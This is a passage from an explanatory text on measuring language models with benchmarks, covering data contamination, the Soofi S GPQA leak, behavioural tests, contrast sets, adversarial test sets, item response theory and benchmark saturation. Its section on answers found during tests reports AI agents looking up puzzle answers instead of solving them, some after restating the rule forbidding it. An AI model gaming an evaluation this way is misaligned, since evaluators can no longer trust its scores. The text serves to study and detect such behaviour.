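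### How exposure fades

In a controlled experiment, researchers plant test items in the training data so they know which ones the model has seen. Bordt and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?*, did this with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, repeating some benchmark questions as many as 144 times. They compared scores on the planted questions with scores on questions they had held out.

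Test questions planted in the training data raised scores when the models had a conventional amount of training for their size, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. With more than five times that amount, the models could forget even questions they had seen 144 times. Many current models get even more training, so a few copies of a test in a huge collection of web text may do little to inflate scores, as with Llemma.

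The effect of leaked questions also depends on when they appear, though, because a model has a long time to forget questions from early in training and almost none to forget those from the last stage. Developers often save their best material for the end, including exam-style questions and answers, so a leaked test is likely to appear there too. The experiment's threshold may not apply exactly to larger models, which generally memorize more from each exposure than the small ones it used.

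### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Writing new problems by hand is slow. For GSM-Symbolic, mentioned earlier, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) instead used templates to generate variants of 100 GSM8K problems. If the James problem is changed so that he writes 4 pages to 3 friends, a model that works through it should do equally well, but a model that has partly memorized the original answer, 624, should do worse.

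Models generally did worse on the variants. Scores fell much more, by up to 65%, when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but was not. For example, they added that five of the kiwis someone had picked were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five.

A drop in score after changing a problem's numbers is better evidence of contamination than a drop after adding an irrelevant clause, provided the new numbers don't make the arithmetic harder. An irrelevant clause changes the task because the solver has to decide what to ignore, and a model could fail at that without having seen any of the original problems. Variants of one problem are not independent items, so chance affects the scores more than the number of variants suggests. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring, then reporting both scores with their intervals.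 They treat a difference larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof, that the model was familiar with the pattern.

Song and colleagues tried a less direct test. Several copies of a model each deleted part of a question, reworded it and added irrelevant material. The model then answered from the combined results. It sometimes did better than when it worked from a single faithful copy of the question. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that fragments of the question helped the model remember it. But they used only 100 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Several rewritten versions may also help a model for the same reason that several attempts do. I would not call a model contaminated on this evidence.

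### Practice on the test task

A model can improve on a benchmark without seeing any of its items if it trains on many questions of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it misconduct. Teaching a model to answer multiple-choice questions is reasonable, but it distorts comparisons with models that have had less of this training.

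Researchers measured the effect of practice on benchmark-style questions by giving many models the same extra training before comparing them. Before this training, newer models did better on MMLU and GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. Afterward, most of that advantage disappeared, so much of the newer models' lead had apparently come from practice on this kind of question.

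Equal preparation shows only which model does better after both have practised. Someone who wants to use a model without further training may care more about the original scores. The method also requires permission to train the models, which outsiders do not have for many commercial ones. It cannot correct for leaked items, because a model that has memorized an answer can still give it after the extra training.

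Practice and leakage can be hard to tell apart. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model on reworded copies of some of a benchmark's items also raises its score on other items from the same benchmark, which it has not seen. This is real learning, but it may be too narrow to help outside the benchmark. A developer could therefore delete every leaked item from the test and still get an inflated score.

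### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, a language model for German and English, with details of its training data. People who examined the data soon found reworded questions from the science test GPQA, including its GPQA Diamond subset, in English and in machine-translated German.

The developers confirmed this. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains that they had meant to include reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, using only the parts intended for training. GPQA has no such part. Its makers published all the questions as one file, which the hosting site labelled "train" by default, so the developers' program, which selected files by label, included it. Three other benchmarks were included by the same mistake, but the developers had not reported scores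 on those.

The model's progress showed no sign of the problem. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 during the stage of training that included the questions, while its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points and its score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose by 9.0. Together, the reworded questions made up only about 0.05% of the training material for that stage.

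We don't know how much of Soofi S's GPQA score came from the leak, but we can compare it with Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture and different training data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond in the first version of the results. That lead looks suspicious because Soofi S was only 1.1 points ahead on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 0.2 points behind on MMLU-Pro. However, Soofi S also led by 15 points on one set of mathematics problems, so its new data did produce large gains elsewhere. GPQA Diamond also has only 198 questions, so chance could account for several points.

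The leak also came late in training, so the model had little time afterwards to forget the leaked questions. Soofi S had far more training for its size than the models in the planted-question experiment, but that would help it forget only questions it had seen early on.

Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages without them for all 16 models in the comparison. The ranking stayed the same. They also began checking each benchmark's original publication to see which parts are meant for training, and searching their training data for word overlap with the tests. Checking the publications addresses the mistake they made, but the overlap search would probably have missed the leaked questions, because they were reworded and many were in another language.

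The Decoder reports that another evaluation, on test data that the model could not have seen, confirmed the remaining results. A member of the consortium ran it, so it was not fully independent. Members also argue that the incident shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the error only because the data was published. They have a point, since outsiders would have seen only a plausible score and a smooth curve if a closed model had contained the same mistake.

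The training data still contains the reworded practice questions from the other benchmarks. These questions give Soofi S practice on the test task, though they are not leaked test items, and a model without such practice would be at a disadvantage in a comparison.

### Answers found while the test runs

An agent with tools may find an answer during the test instead of working it out, even if its training data don't contain the answers and the benchmark is newer than the model.

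In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode measured how often models cheat on Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles. They ran 22 models on 23 puzzles of medium difficulty under three sets of instructions. One set had no rule against looking up answers, one required the agents to solve the puzzles legitimately, and one listed forbidden actions, with automatic failure as the penalty. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked the log of every attempt, and a person settled the cases that remained in dispute.

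| Instructions | Attempts that passed | Passed with no sign of looking for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Told to solve it legitimately | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| List of forbidden actions | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Under the first set of instructions, which didn't forbid looking for the answer, 78 of the 210 successful attempts involved doing so, and 21 of the 22 models did it at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues call this cheating. The word seems harsh given those instructions, but those 78 successes still can't count as evidence that an agent solved the puzzle.

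Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far lower rates:

| Audit | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | Successes due to found answers, out of all logs | At least 0.3% |
| Meerkat, 2026 | Successes with cheating, out of all successes | 3.4% (16 of 464) |
| Dreadnode, no rule | Successes with cheating, out of all successes | 37.1% (78 of 210) |
| Dreadnode, no rule | The same successes, out of all attempts | 15.4% (78 of 506) |

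Hamin and Edelman reported the first figure for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. It is a share of all logs, so the comparable Dreadnode figure is 15.4%, not 37.1%. The difference is still fiftyfold.

Instructions may explain much of the gap between Dreadnode's rate and those in other evaluations. With the list of forbidden actions, the Dreadnode rate fell to 5.9% of successes and 2.2% of all attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have had similar rules by default. They also used a wider definition, which counted attempts to look up the answer even if nobody could confirm that the agent had found it. In some of the 78 successes, the agent may therefore have solved the task itself after a failed search.

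The audits probably also differed in how well they detected cheating. CAISI used language models to score logs against a list of known kinds of cheating, and described its figure as a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their language-model reviewer missed signs of cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, so they added the pattern-matching program. The audits also covered different models and puzzles. Without testing each difference separately, we cannot tell how much each contributed.

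### How many of the found answers mattered?

The 15-point gap between 41.5% and 26.1% overstates the inflation. The lower score treats every puzzle on which an agent looked for the answer as one it could not solve, but the runs with rules show that agents could solve some of them legitimately. Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 puzzles, only 8 of them cleanly. When told to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly.

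Across all models, clean successes rose to between 34% and 36% when the instructions forbade looking up answers. The original 41.5% was therefore probably inflated by closer to 6 or 7 points than 15, and perhaps by less, since agents could presumably have solved some of the remaining suspect puzzles without looking up the answers. This estimate is rough because each model attempted each puzzle only once under each set of instructions, and the rules may have changed the agents' effort in other ways. Even when no cheating occurred in either run, a puzzle's outcome differed between conditions 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues advise against interpreting a difference of four puzzles or fewer for a single model.

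Rules are easy to write, but they do not secure a test. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still had at least one success that involved looking for the answer. In seven attempts, the agent's reasoning mentioned the rule before the agent broke it. Angulo and colleagues do not accept such instructions as a safeguard, because the evaluator would be relying on the system under test to obey them.

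Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a more direct check of whether found answers affected the score. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that models are meant to answer through long web searches, without finding the benchmark's own answers. Anthropic used an improved review and flagged 11 questions that a group of agents had answered in an unintended way. It then blocked access to the leaked answers and reran those questions. The agents still got 8 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 questions for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 5 remained correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

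These corrections are smaller than the standard error of about 1 point from the choice of questions. They do not show that found answers are always harmless on BrowseComp, because the review covers only the cases it could detect. Rerunning only the flagged successes also biases the result, because the score can only stay the same or fall, and an agent that solves a question half the time will fail some reruns by chance. Rerunning some unflagged successes too would show how many failures to expect from chance.

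For a single-agent version of the test, Anthropic simply marked the 3 newly flagged answers wrong. This is a reasonable way to avoid inflating the score, but the reruns suggest it can slightly understate what the agent could have done.

### How to check a gain for contamination

1. **Write down what is known about each kind of exposure.** Record separately whether either system could have met copies, paraphrases, similar tasks or answers during the test. If the developer has not disclosed enough to tell, write "unknown", as Angulo and colleagues recommend. They examined 41 model reports and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all the kinds of contamination in their scheme. They also found that two trained readers often disagreed about how to apply the categories, so it helps to state the evidence for each entry.

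2. **Search the training data, if they are public.** Search by meaning as well as by shared words, and include translations. Check files against the benchmark's original publication instead of trusting their labels. For a closed model, one can test whether it reproduces items word for word, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified. A positive result is good evidence of exposure, but a negative one is weak, because a model can use an answer that it cannot recite on request.

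3. **Separate the exposed items from the rest.** Take the earlier 630-item test, on which system B fixes 30 items and breaks 24 compared with system A. Suppose a search finds reworded copies of 70 items in B's training data and none in A's:

| | Items | B fixes | B breaks | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies found | 70 | 11 | 1 | +10 |
| No copies found | 560 | 19 | 23 | −4 |
| Whole test | 630 | 30 | 24 | +6 |

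B's advantage on the exposed items is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), and B shows no sign of an advantage elsewhere (p = 0.64). The leak is a good explanation for B's lead, but it is not proven, because the 70 items may have something else in common, such as a topic that B handles well. Retraining B without the copies would show whether the leak caused the lead, but usually only B's developer can do that.

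4. **Run both systems on new items.** Build a matched set as described earlier, and include some models that cannot have seen the old test. Then compare the drops. Suppose A goes from 504 correct to 498 on 630 new items, while B goes from 510 to 480. B has dropped by 24 items more than A, or 3.8 points, which is slightly more than chance would usually produce. Contamination, practice on the old style of item and adaptive overfitting could each cause this. If B does not drop, the new items may simply be easier for it, as may have happened with the newly written word-sense items.

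5. **Reword the old items and change their numbers.** Have people confirm that the new versions are equally hard. A larger drop for B than for A suggests that B knew the particular wording or answer. This check misses a model that has learned the answer well enough to recognize the question in any wording.

6. **For agents, put the answers out of reach and read the logs.** Give both systems the same rules and the same access. Rerun the suspect successes several times without the leaked answers, along with some ordinary successes for comparison. If reruns are impossible, report the score twice, once counting the suspect successes as right and once counting them as wrong. The score without leaks should lie between the two, apart from chance and any cases the review missed.

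7. **State how much contamination the check could have missed.** Suppose a reviewer reads the logs of 100 randomly chosen items and finds no sign of a found answer. Even if the reviewer never overlooks anything, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. On the 630-item test, that would be about 19 items, three times the size of B's lead.

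## Designing a test that is harder to overfit

The checks so far apply to existing benchmarks. Someone building a new test, or choosing between several, can avoid some of the same faults. NLP researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but each deals with only some of the faults.

### Four criteria for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, set out four criteria:

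1. **Validity.** A system that does much better on the benchmark should be better at the task. The items have to cover the full range of language that the task involves, and shortcuts must not be enough for a near-human score.
2. **Reliable labels.** Makers should remove wrong labels and decide what to do when careful people disagree. Does "Ed ate a burrito" entail "Ed ate a sandwich"? Most Americans would say no, but some officials have argued for yes. Makers can drop such items, accept several answers, or ask systems to predict how people's answers divide.
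3. **Statistical power.** The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
4. **No reward for harmful bias.** Since no single data set can guarantee this, Bowman and Dahl suggest a separate small test for each kind of social bias, with the results reported next to the main score.

They believed that no benchmark of a difficult, broad language task met all four.

As systems improve, a test needs more items to detect the same proportional drop in errors. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the smaller gain takes about 100 times as many items. By the power formula given earlier, that holds only if the two pairs of systems disagree on the same share of items. Very accurate systems usually disagree less, and if disagreements fall in proportion to errors, the factor is 10.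 Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour, even if writing an item takes one minute and each label takes 45 seconds.

### Behavioural tests

A high overall score can hide a failure at a basic skill. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, looks for such failures with a method from software engineering. The tester lists the skills a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

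| Kind of test | What the tester does | Example for a system that judges sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple items with known answers | "The food is not poor" should not count as negative |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not matter | Replacing one city with another should leave the verdict alone |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a known effect | Adding "You are lame" should not make a message more positive |

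The last two kinds need no gold labels, so the tester can use unlabelled text. For the first kind, the tester can save work by using templates. A sentence with slots for a negation, a verb and a noun produces hundreds of items, and a language model can suggest words for the slots.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the film reviews of SST-2. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three services failed at least 90% of the time, BERT 85% and RoBERTa 7%. The usual test had not revealed BERT's weakness. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation items that contain a negation, presumably because most of them can be solved without handling the negation properly.

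The method can also expose social bias. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT reading-comprehension model short texts in which a woman was a doctor and a man was not, then asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly named the man 89.1% of the time, but when the sexes were swapped, it wrongly named the woman 3.2% of the time.

In a small user study, 18 people with NLP experience each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, while those who had the list of skills and the template tool found 6.2. Microsoft's team, which already had special tests for negation, also found new bugs in a session of about five hours.

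The tester decides what goes into CheckList's templates, so its failure rates don't measure how often a model errs in ordinary use. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with neutral sentences, which is unsurprising because its training data had only positive and negative labels. Items from one template are also not independent, as with GSM-Symbolic. And a developer can train on published templates, as researchers did with HANS, without removing the weakness elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues offer CheckList as a supplement to benchmarks, which seems right because it is good at finding faults but poorly suited to ranking systems.

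### Contrast sets

Contrast sets deal with shortcuts that the training and test items share. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend the following steps:

1. List the kinds of language or reasoning that the benchmark is meant to cover.
2. Draw items from the existing test set.
3. Have experts, ideally the benchmark's makers, change each item slightly so that its answer changes. Most of the wording stays, and so do most of the misleading cues. The experts should not watch a model's answers while they edit, or they will end up writing items against that model.
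4. Record what each edit changes, so that errors can be sorted by type later.
5. Have other people answer some original and edited items, to check that the edits are no harder.

One pair comes from MATRES, a test of the order of events:

| | Sentence | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut. | Being picked |
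| Edited | The same sentence with "before" in place of "once" | The normal progression |

A system that ignores the word "once" or "before" gives the same answer both times. It gets one item right and one wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. The consistency score gives no credit for this:

consistency = (sets in which the system gets every item right, including the original) / (all sets)

The system in the example has a consistency of zero. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten data sets and tested a leading model of the time on each. These are five of them:

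| Data set | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MATRES (order of events) | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| NLVR2 (sentences about pairs of photographs) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| English grammar (what a phrase attaches to) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Consistency gets stricter as the sets grow. A system with an independent 80% chance of answering each item correctly gets 64% of pairs completely right, but only 41% of sets of four. BoolQ has almost five edits per question and IMDb has one, so their consistency scores are not comparable.

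The IMDb row also shows that for roughly a fifth of the reviews, the model gave the same verdict before and after an edit that reversed the reviewer's opinion. Its error rates were 6.2% on the original test and 15.8% on the edited reviews, which add up to 22.0%, and it failed 22.2% of the pairs. Because these totals nearly match, it must have been wrong on both versions of a review very rarely. In almost every failed pair, then, it got exactly one version right. Since a verdict can only be positive or negative and the edit reverses the correct one, it must have given both versions the same verdict.

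Harder items explain only part of the drops. On four data sets, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and 100 edited ones. Their score barely changed on IMDb, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, which tests what pronouns and names refer to, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, while the model's fell from 70.5 to 55.4.

Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them would take about 17 to 50 hours. Edits to the grammar items took 15 minutes each, and there were only 150. Small tests have wide margins of error. For example, BoolQ's 59.0% is based on 70 sets, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way.

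Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A low score shows that a system lacks part of the ability, but a high score does not prove that it has the whole ability, because experts can try only some of the possible edits. The experts may also have writing habits that a system could learn if the edited items went into its training data.

### Writing items that a model fails

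If current systems do too well on a test, its makers can ask people for items that those systems get wrong. *Adversarial NLI* did this for natural language inference:

1. A worker receives a premise and a label, such as "contradiction", and writes a hypothesis to fit.
2. A model guesses the label, and the worker sees its guess. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
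3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, with a third to break a tie.
4. The verified errors supply the development and test sets. The training set also includes items that the model got right.
5. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and start another round.

There were three rounds, with BERT as the opponent in the first and a group of RoBERTa models in each of the other two. The share of attempts that produced a verified error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and was 8.6% in the third, which used more varied texts. The items also stayed hard for a while. RoBERTa scored about 91% on MNLI, but only 44.4% on the third round even after training on all three rounds.

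*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public website with four initial tasks: inference, reading comprehension, sentiment and hate speech. For each task, between 33% and 44% of the items collected were verified model errors. Kiela and colleagues took this as clear evidence that language processing was far from solved. But people wrote these items to fool the models, so the models' error rates on ordinary text could have been much lower.

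### Bowman's case against adversarial test sets

Bowman, in the slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, argues that a test made entirely of one system's errors can measure neither how able a system is nor which of two systems is better. Suppose three systems answer the same 1,000 ordinary items, and a benchmark maker keeps the 100 that system A got wrong:

| System | Correct on all 1,000 | Of A's 100 errors, also wrong | Score on the new test |
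|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 900 | 60 | 40% |
| C | 800 | 30 | 70% |

System C makes twice as many mistakes as the others but still comes first, for the same reason that hardEN favoured systems unlike the ones used to define it. Bowman and Dahl warn that this rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better".

The absolute scores are no more informative than the ranking. A's score is zero by construction, though it can do 90% of the ordinary items. Bowman points out that a person would also score zero on a test made only of items they had got wrong, and nobody would conclude that the person could not understand language.

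*Adversarial NLI*'s own results contain a reversal of this kind:

| Accuracy | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 86.3% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| RoBERTa, the opponent in round 3 | 91.0% | 71.2% | 20.4% |

RoBERTa leads by 5 points on MNLI and by 14 on the first round, but trails by 13 on the round whose examples people wrote to fool it. Random guessing would score 33%.

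Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the problem more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered existing items instead of collecting new ones. Their program trained many simple classifiers on the internal representations of one model, the adversary, and removed the items that most of them got right. It repeated this until few easy items remained. They did this with 18 adversaries on four data sets.

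Stronger adversaries generally left harder items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest adversary. But the models' ranking depended on which adversary filtered the items. When a model was tested on items filtered with its own pretrained version, it usually fell several places and never rose. Some of these changes in rank were probably due to chance, because all the scores on the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI were within about ten points of each other. On the two tests of common sense, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

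The filter also kept a disproportionate number of items that annotators had disagreed on. A test built this way therefore needs a label audit like the one described earlier, and scoring it against a single majority answer can be misleading.

### The reply from adversarial collection's defenders

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems in critical uses. To avoid building a test around one model's quirks, they suggest collecting examples against several models of different designs. They also recommend scoring systems on every round, together with good static tests, so that a new system can't score well by fixing the latest weakness while reintroducing older ones. They note that annual translation contests have changed their data for years without much trouble comparing results.

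*Adversarial NLI* acknowledges that having people write test items to fool a model is expensive. Each item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. The harder items may still be good value if they stay useful for longer. The paper also acknowledges that items can't be tested against future models as they are written, and that people trying to fool a model may write unnatural text.

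Using a varied group of models as opponents should make rankings fairer, as Phang and colleagues agree, but a filter could still favour disputed items. It also doesn't address Bowman's point about absolute scores, because the score would still depend on which models were in the group. Mixing in ordinary items, as Kiela and colleagues also suggest, does more to address that point.

Adversarial items are more useful for other purposes than for ranking models. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled the development items by kind of inference so that researchers could see which kinds are hard for each model. A benchmark maker can then collect a representative sample of those kinds without a model in the loop. Bowman and Dahl also think contests could be useful for comparing how hard it is for people to fool each of several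 systems. If the same people put the same effort into fooling every system, no system is disadvantaged by being the only one they tried to fool.

### Item response theory

Psychologists use item response theory to estimate the difficulty of test items and the ability of the people taking them at the same time. An evaluator can treat AI systems as the test takers. The two-parameter form is a simpler version of the formula that Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels:

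P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. When θ equals b, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Software looks for the values of a, b and θ that make the whole table of right and wrong answers most probable.

Suppose system A has an ability of 0.5 and system B an ability of 1.5:

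| Item | a | b | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 2 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Too easy | 2 | −2 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Too hard | 2 | 5 | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Barely related to ability | 0.1 | 1 | 49% | 51% |
| Suspect | −1 | 1 | 62% | 38% |

Only the useful item separates the two systems in the right direction. An item's information about a system's ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is how sharply the item distinguishes between ability levels and P is the system's probability of answering correctly. For a system with an ability of 1, the useful item gives 1 unit of information and the item barely related to ability gives 0.0025, so it would take 400 of the weaker items to replace one useful item. A test maker with a limited budget can therefore gain precision by choosing better items as well as by adding more.

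An item does not separate systems if its discrimination is near zero or its difficulty is far outside the range of the systems' abilities. A negative discrimination, as in the last row, again suggests a wrong label.

People should read the flagged items before deleting any. An item can have low discrimination because it tests a valid skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't cover, and removing it would make the benchmark narrower. An item that is too hard now may distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones in the next generation. The estimates also require answers from many systems, preferably unrelated ones. If every system gets an item wrong, it may be faulty or just hard for all of them, and their scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

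### From item responses to construct validity

A single ability score can still mislead if the items measure several things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, tries to separate the capabilities behind a set of scores. It uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

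The thesis adapts a three-parameter formula from item response theory, which allows for guessing. A model's expected score on a subtask is

c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−α(x − β)))

where c is the score from guessing, α and β are the subtask's discrimination and difficulty, and x is the model's standing on the underlying capabilities. Allowing for guessing matters because the subtasks have between 2 and 19 options.

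Large models do better than small ones on most subtasks. Standard factor analysis, which explains many scores with a few hidden traits, therefore tends to produce one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects size. Observational scaling laws, another approach, don't account for the quirks of individual tests, such as unusual wording. The thesis combines the two approaches in a model where size affects several capabilities, the capabilities affect the scores, and each subtask has its own error.

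The combined model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, even after accounting for its complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out subtasks more accurately than the scaling laws did. This is useful evidence about validity because, if several tests of "reasoning" measure one capability, a model's results on some of them should predict its results on the others, beyond what its size predicts.

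The left-out subtasks came from the same collection and had the same multiple-choice format, so this is a modest test of generalization. The method also treats all questions in a subtask as equally difficult. Statistics can show that some scores are correlated, but a person still has to argue that what they share should be called "reasoning".

### Private tests and renewed tests

A private test keeps its items out of training data. Developers can still overfit to it if they submit many systems and see every score, a problem the Ladder limits. Outsiders also can't check its labels or look for shortcuts. A compromise is to publish the items encrypted, along with the key, so that programs collecting web text can't read them. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) points out that encryption doesn't protect example items that the test's makers print in their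 papers.

Another option is to replace the test questions regularly. LiveBench, which began in 2024, draws questions from recent material such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench records the dates of programming-contest problems, so an evaluator can count only those published after a model's training data ended. This avoids the problem of leaked copies until the new questions have been public for a while, but developers can still train models on the format.

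Renewal also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Suppose an old system scored 70% on the spring edition and a new one scores 72% on the autumn edition. The gain looks like 2 points, but if the old system scores 64% on the autumn edition, the new one is 8 points ahead on the same items. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that makes it easier to rerun old systems on new editions, because developers submit their models and the platform runs them. If a company has withdrawn the old model, it can't be rerun, but the two systems can still be compared on private items kept in every edition.

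Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful for longer. They studied the saturation of 60 text benchmarks, meaning the loss of reliable differences between the top systems. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with its standard error:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

S is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its error. Using a threshold of 0.7, the study classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as saturated. It found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and it advises benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

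The advice is sensible, but the comparison is very weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, compared with 29 of the 56 public ones, an exact test would have given p = 0.11. The study therefore can't show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones. It also measured saturation at one point in time, not how quickly each benchmark became saturated. A private test should still saturate if systems really master its task, but secrecy can prevent high scores that come from leaked answers.

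The count of 29 also depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who replace the number of items in the standard error with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate. Take a test with 10,000 items on which the best system scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%. The index treats it as having 100 items, which gives S = 0.82, or saturated. With all 10,000 items counted, S is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

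Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. The benefit of a larger test comes partly from how the index is calculated, since more items reduce the standard error. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend renewing benchmarks regularly, but they support this with examples rather than a statistical comparison of renewed and fixed benchmarks.

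### Matching the remedy to the fault

Gevers and colleagues compared 13 proposed remedies with eight kinds of fault and found none that solved them all. They credit filtering, for example, with improving the quality of labels, but the filter that Phang and colleagues tested kept the most disputed items. A maker therefore has to combine remedies and check what each one leaves unsolved:

| Fault | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
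|---|---|---|
| Cues in the wording give answers away | Contrast sets, scored for consistency | The edits miss a cue or add a new one |
| A high score hides a missing basic skill | Behavioural tests such as CheckList | Developers train on the templates |
| Labels are wrong or disputed | Several independent labels per item, with item response theory to find suspects | Annotators share a mistake |
| The test can't separate the leading systems | More items, especially near those systems' ability | The items become too easy as systems improve |
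| Most items are too easy | Adversarial collection to find weaknesses, then a representative sample of those kinds of item | A test made only of one model's errors distorts the ranking |
| Answers leak into training data | Private items, or new items with known dates | Outsiders can't check private items, and new ones soon become old |
| Developers tune to the test | Limited feedback, such as the Ladder, and regular renewal | Editions differ in difficulty |
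| The score rewards social bias | A separate test for each kind of bias | Developers leave the results out of their reports |
| The items are narrower than the claim | A list of the skills to cover, and a check that scores predict results on other tests | The other tests share the same format or gaps |

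## Wording the conclusion: claiming too much and claiming too little

The familiar mistake in wording a conclusion is to claim more than the checks support, but researchers also describe systems as weaker than they are.

### What benchmark papers leave out

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduce language-model benchmarks, to see how well the papers support their claims. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and NLP, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522, and experts then read those and kept 445. On a sample of 50 articles, the model's screening had an F1 of 84% against human decisions, so it may have dropped some relevant papers.

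A team of 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. Only about 71 of the papers (16%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78%) defined the ability they set out to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only a little over half of the papers argued for their benchmark's validity.

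These percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means the two reviewers would give the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

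Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and try them out on the GSM8K mathematics test:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | States its scope, school problems with basic arithmetic, but does not separate reading comprehension from reasoning |
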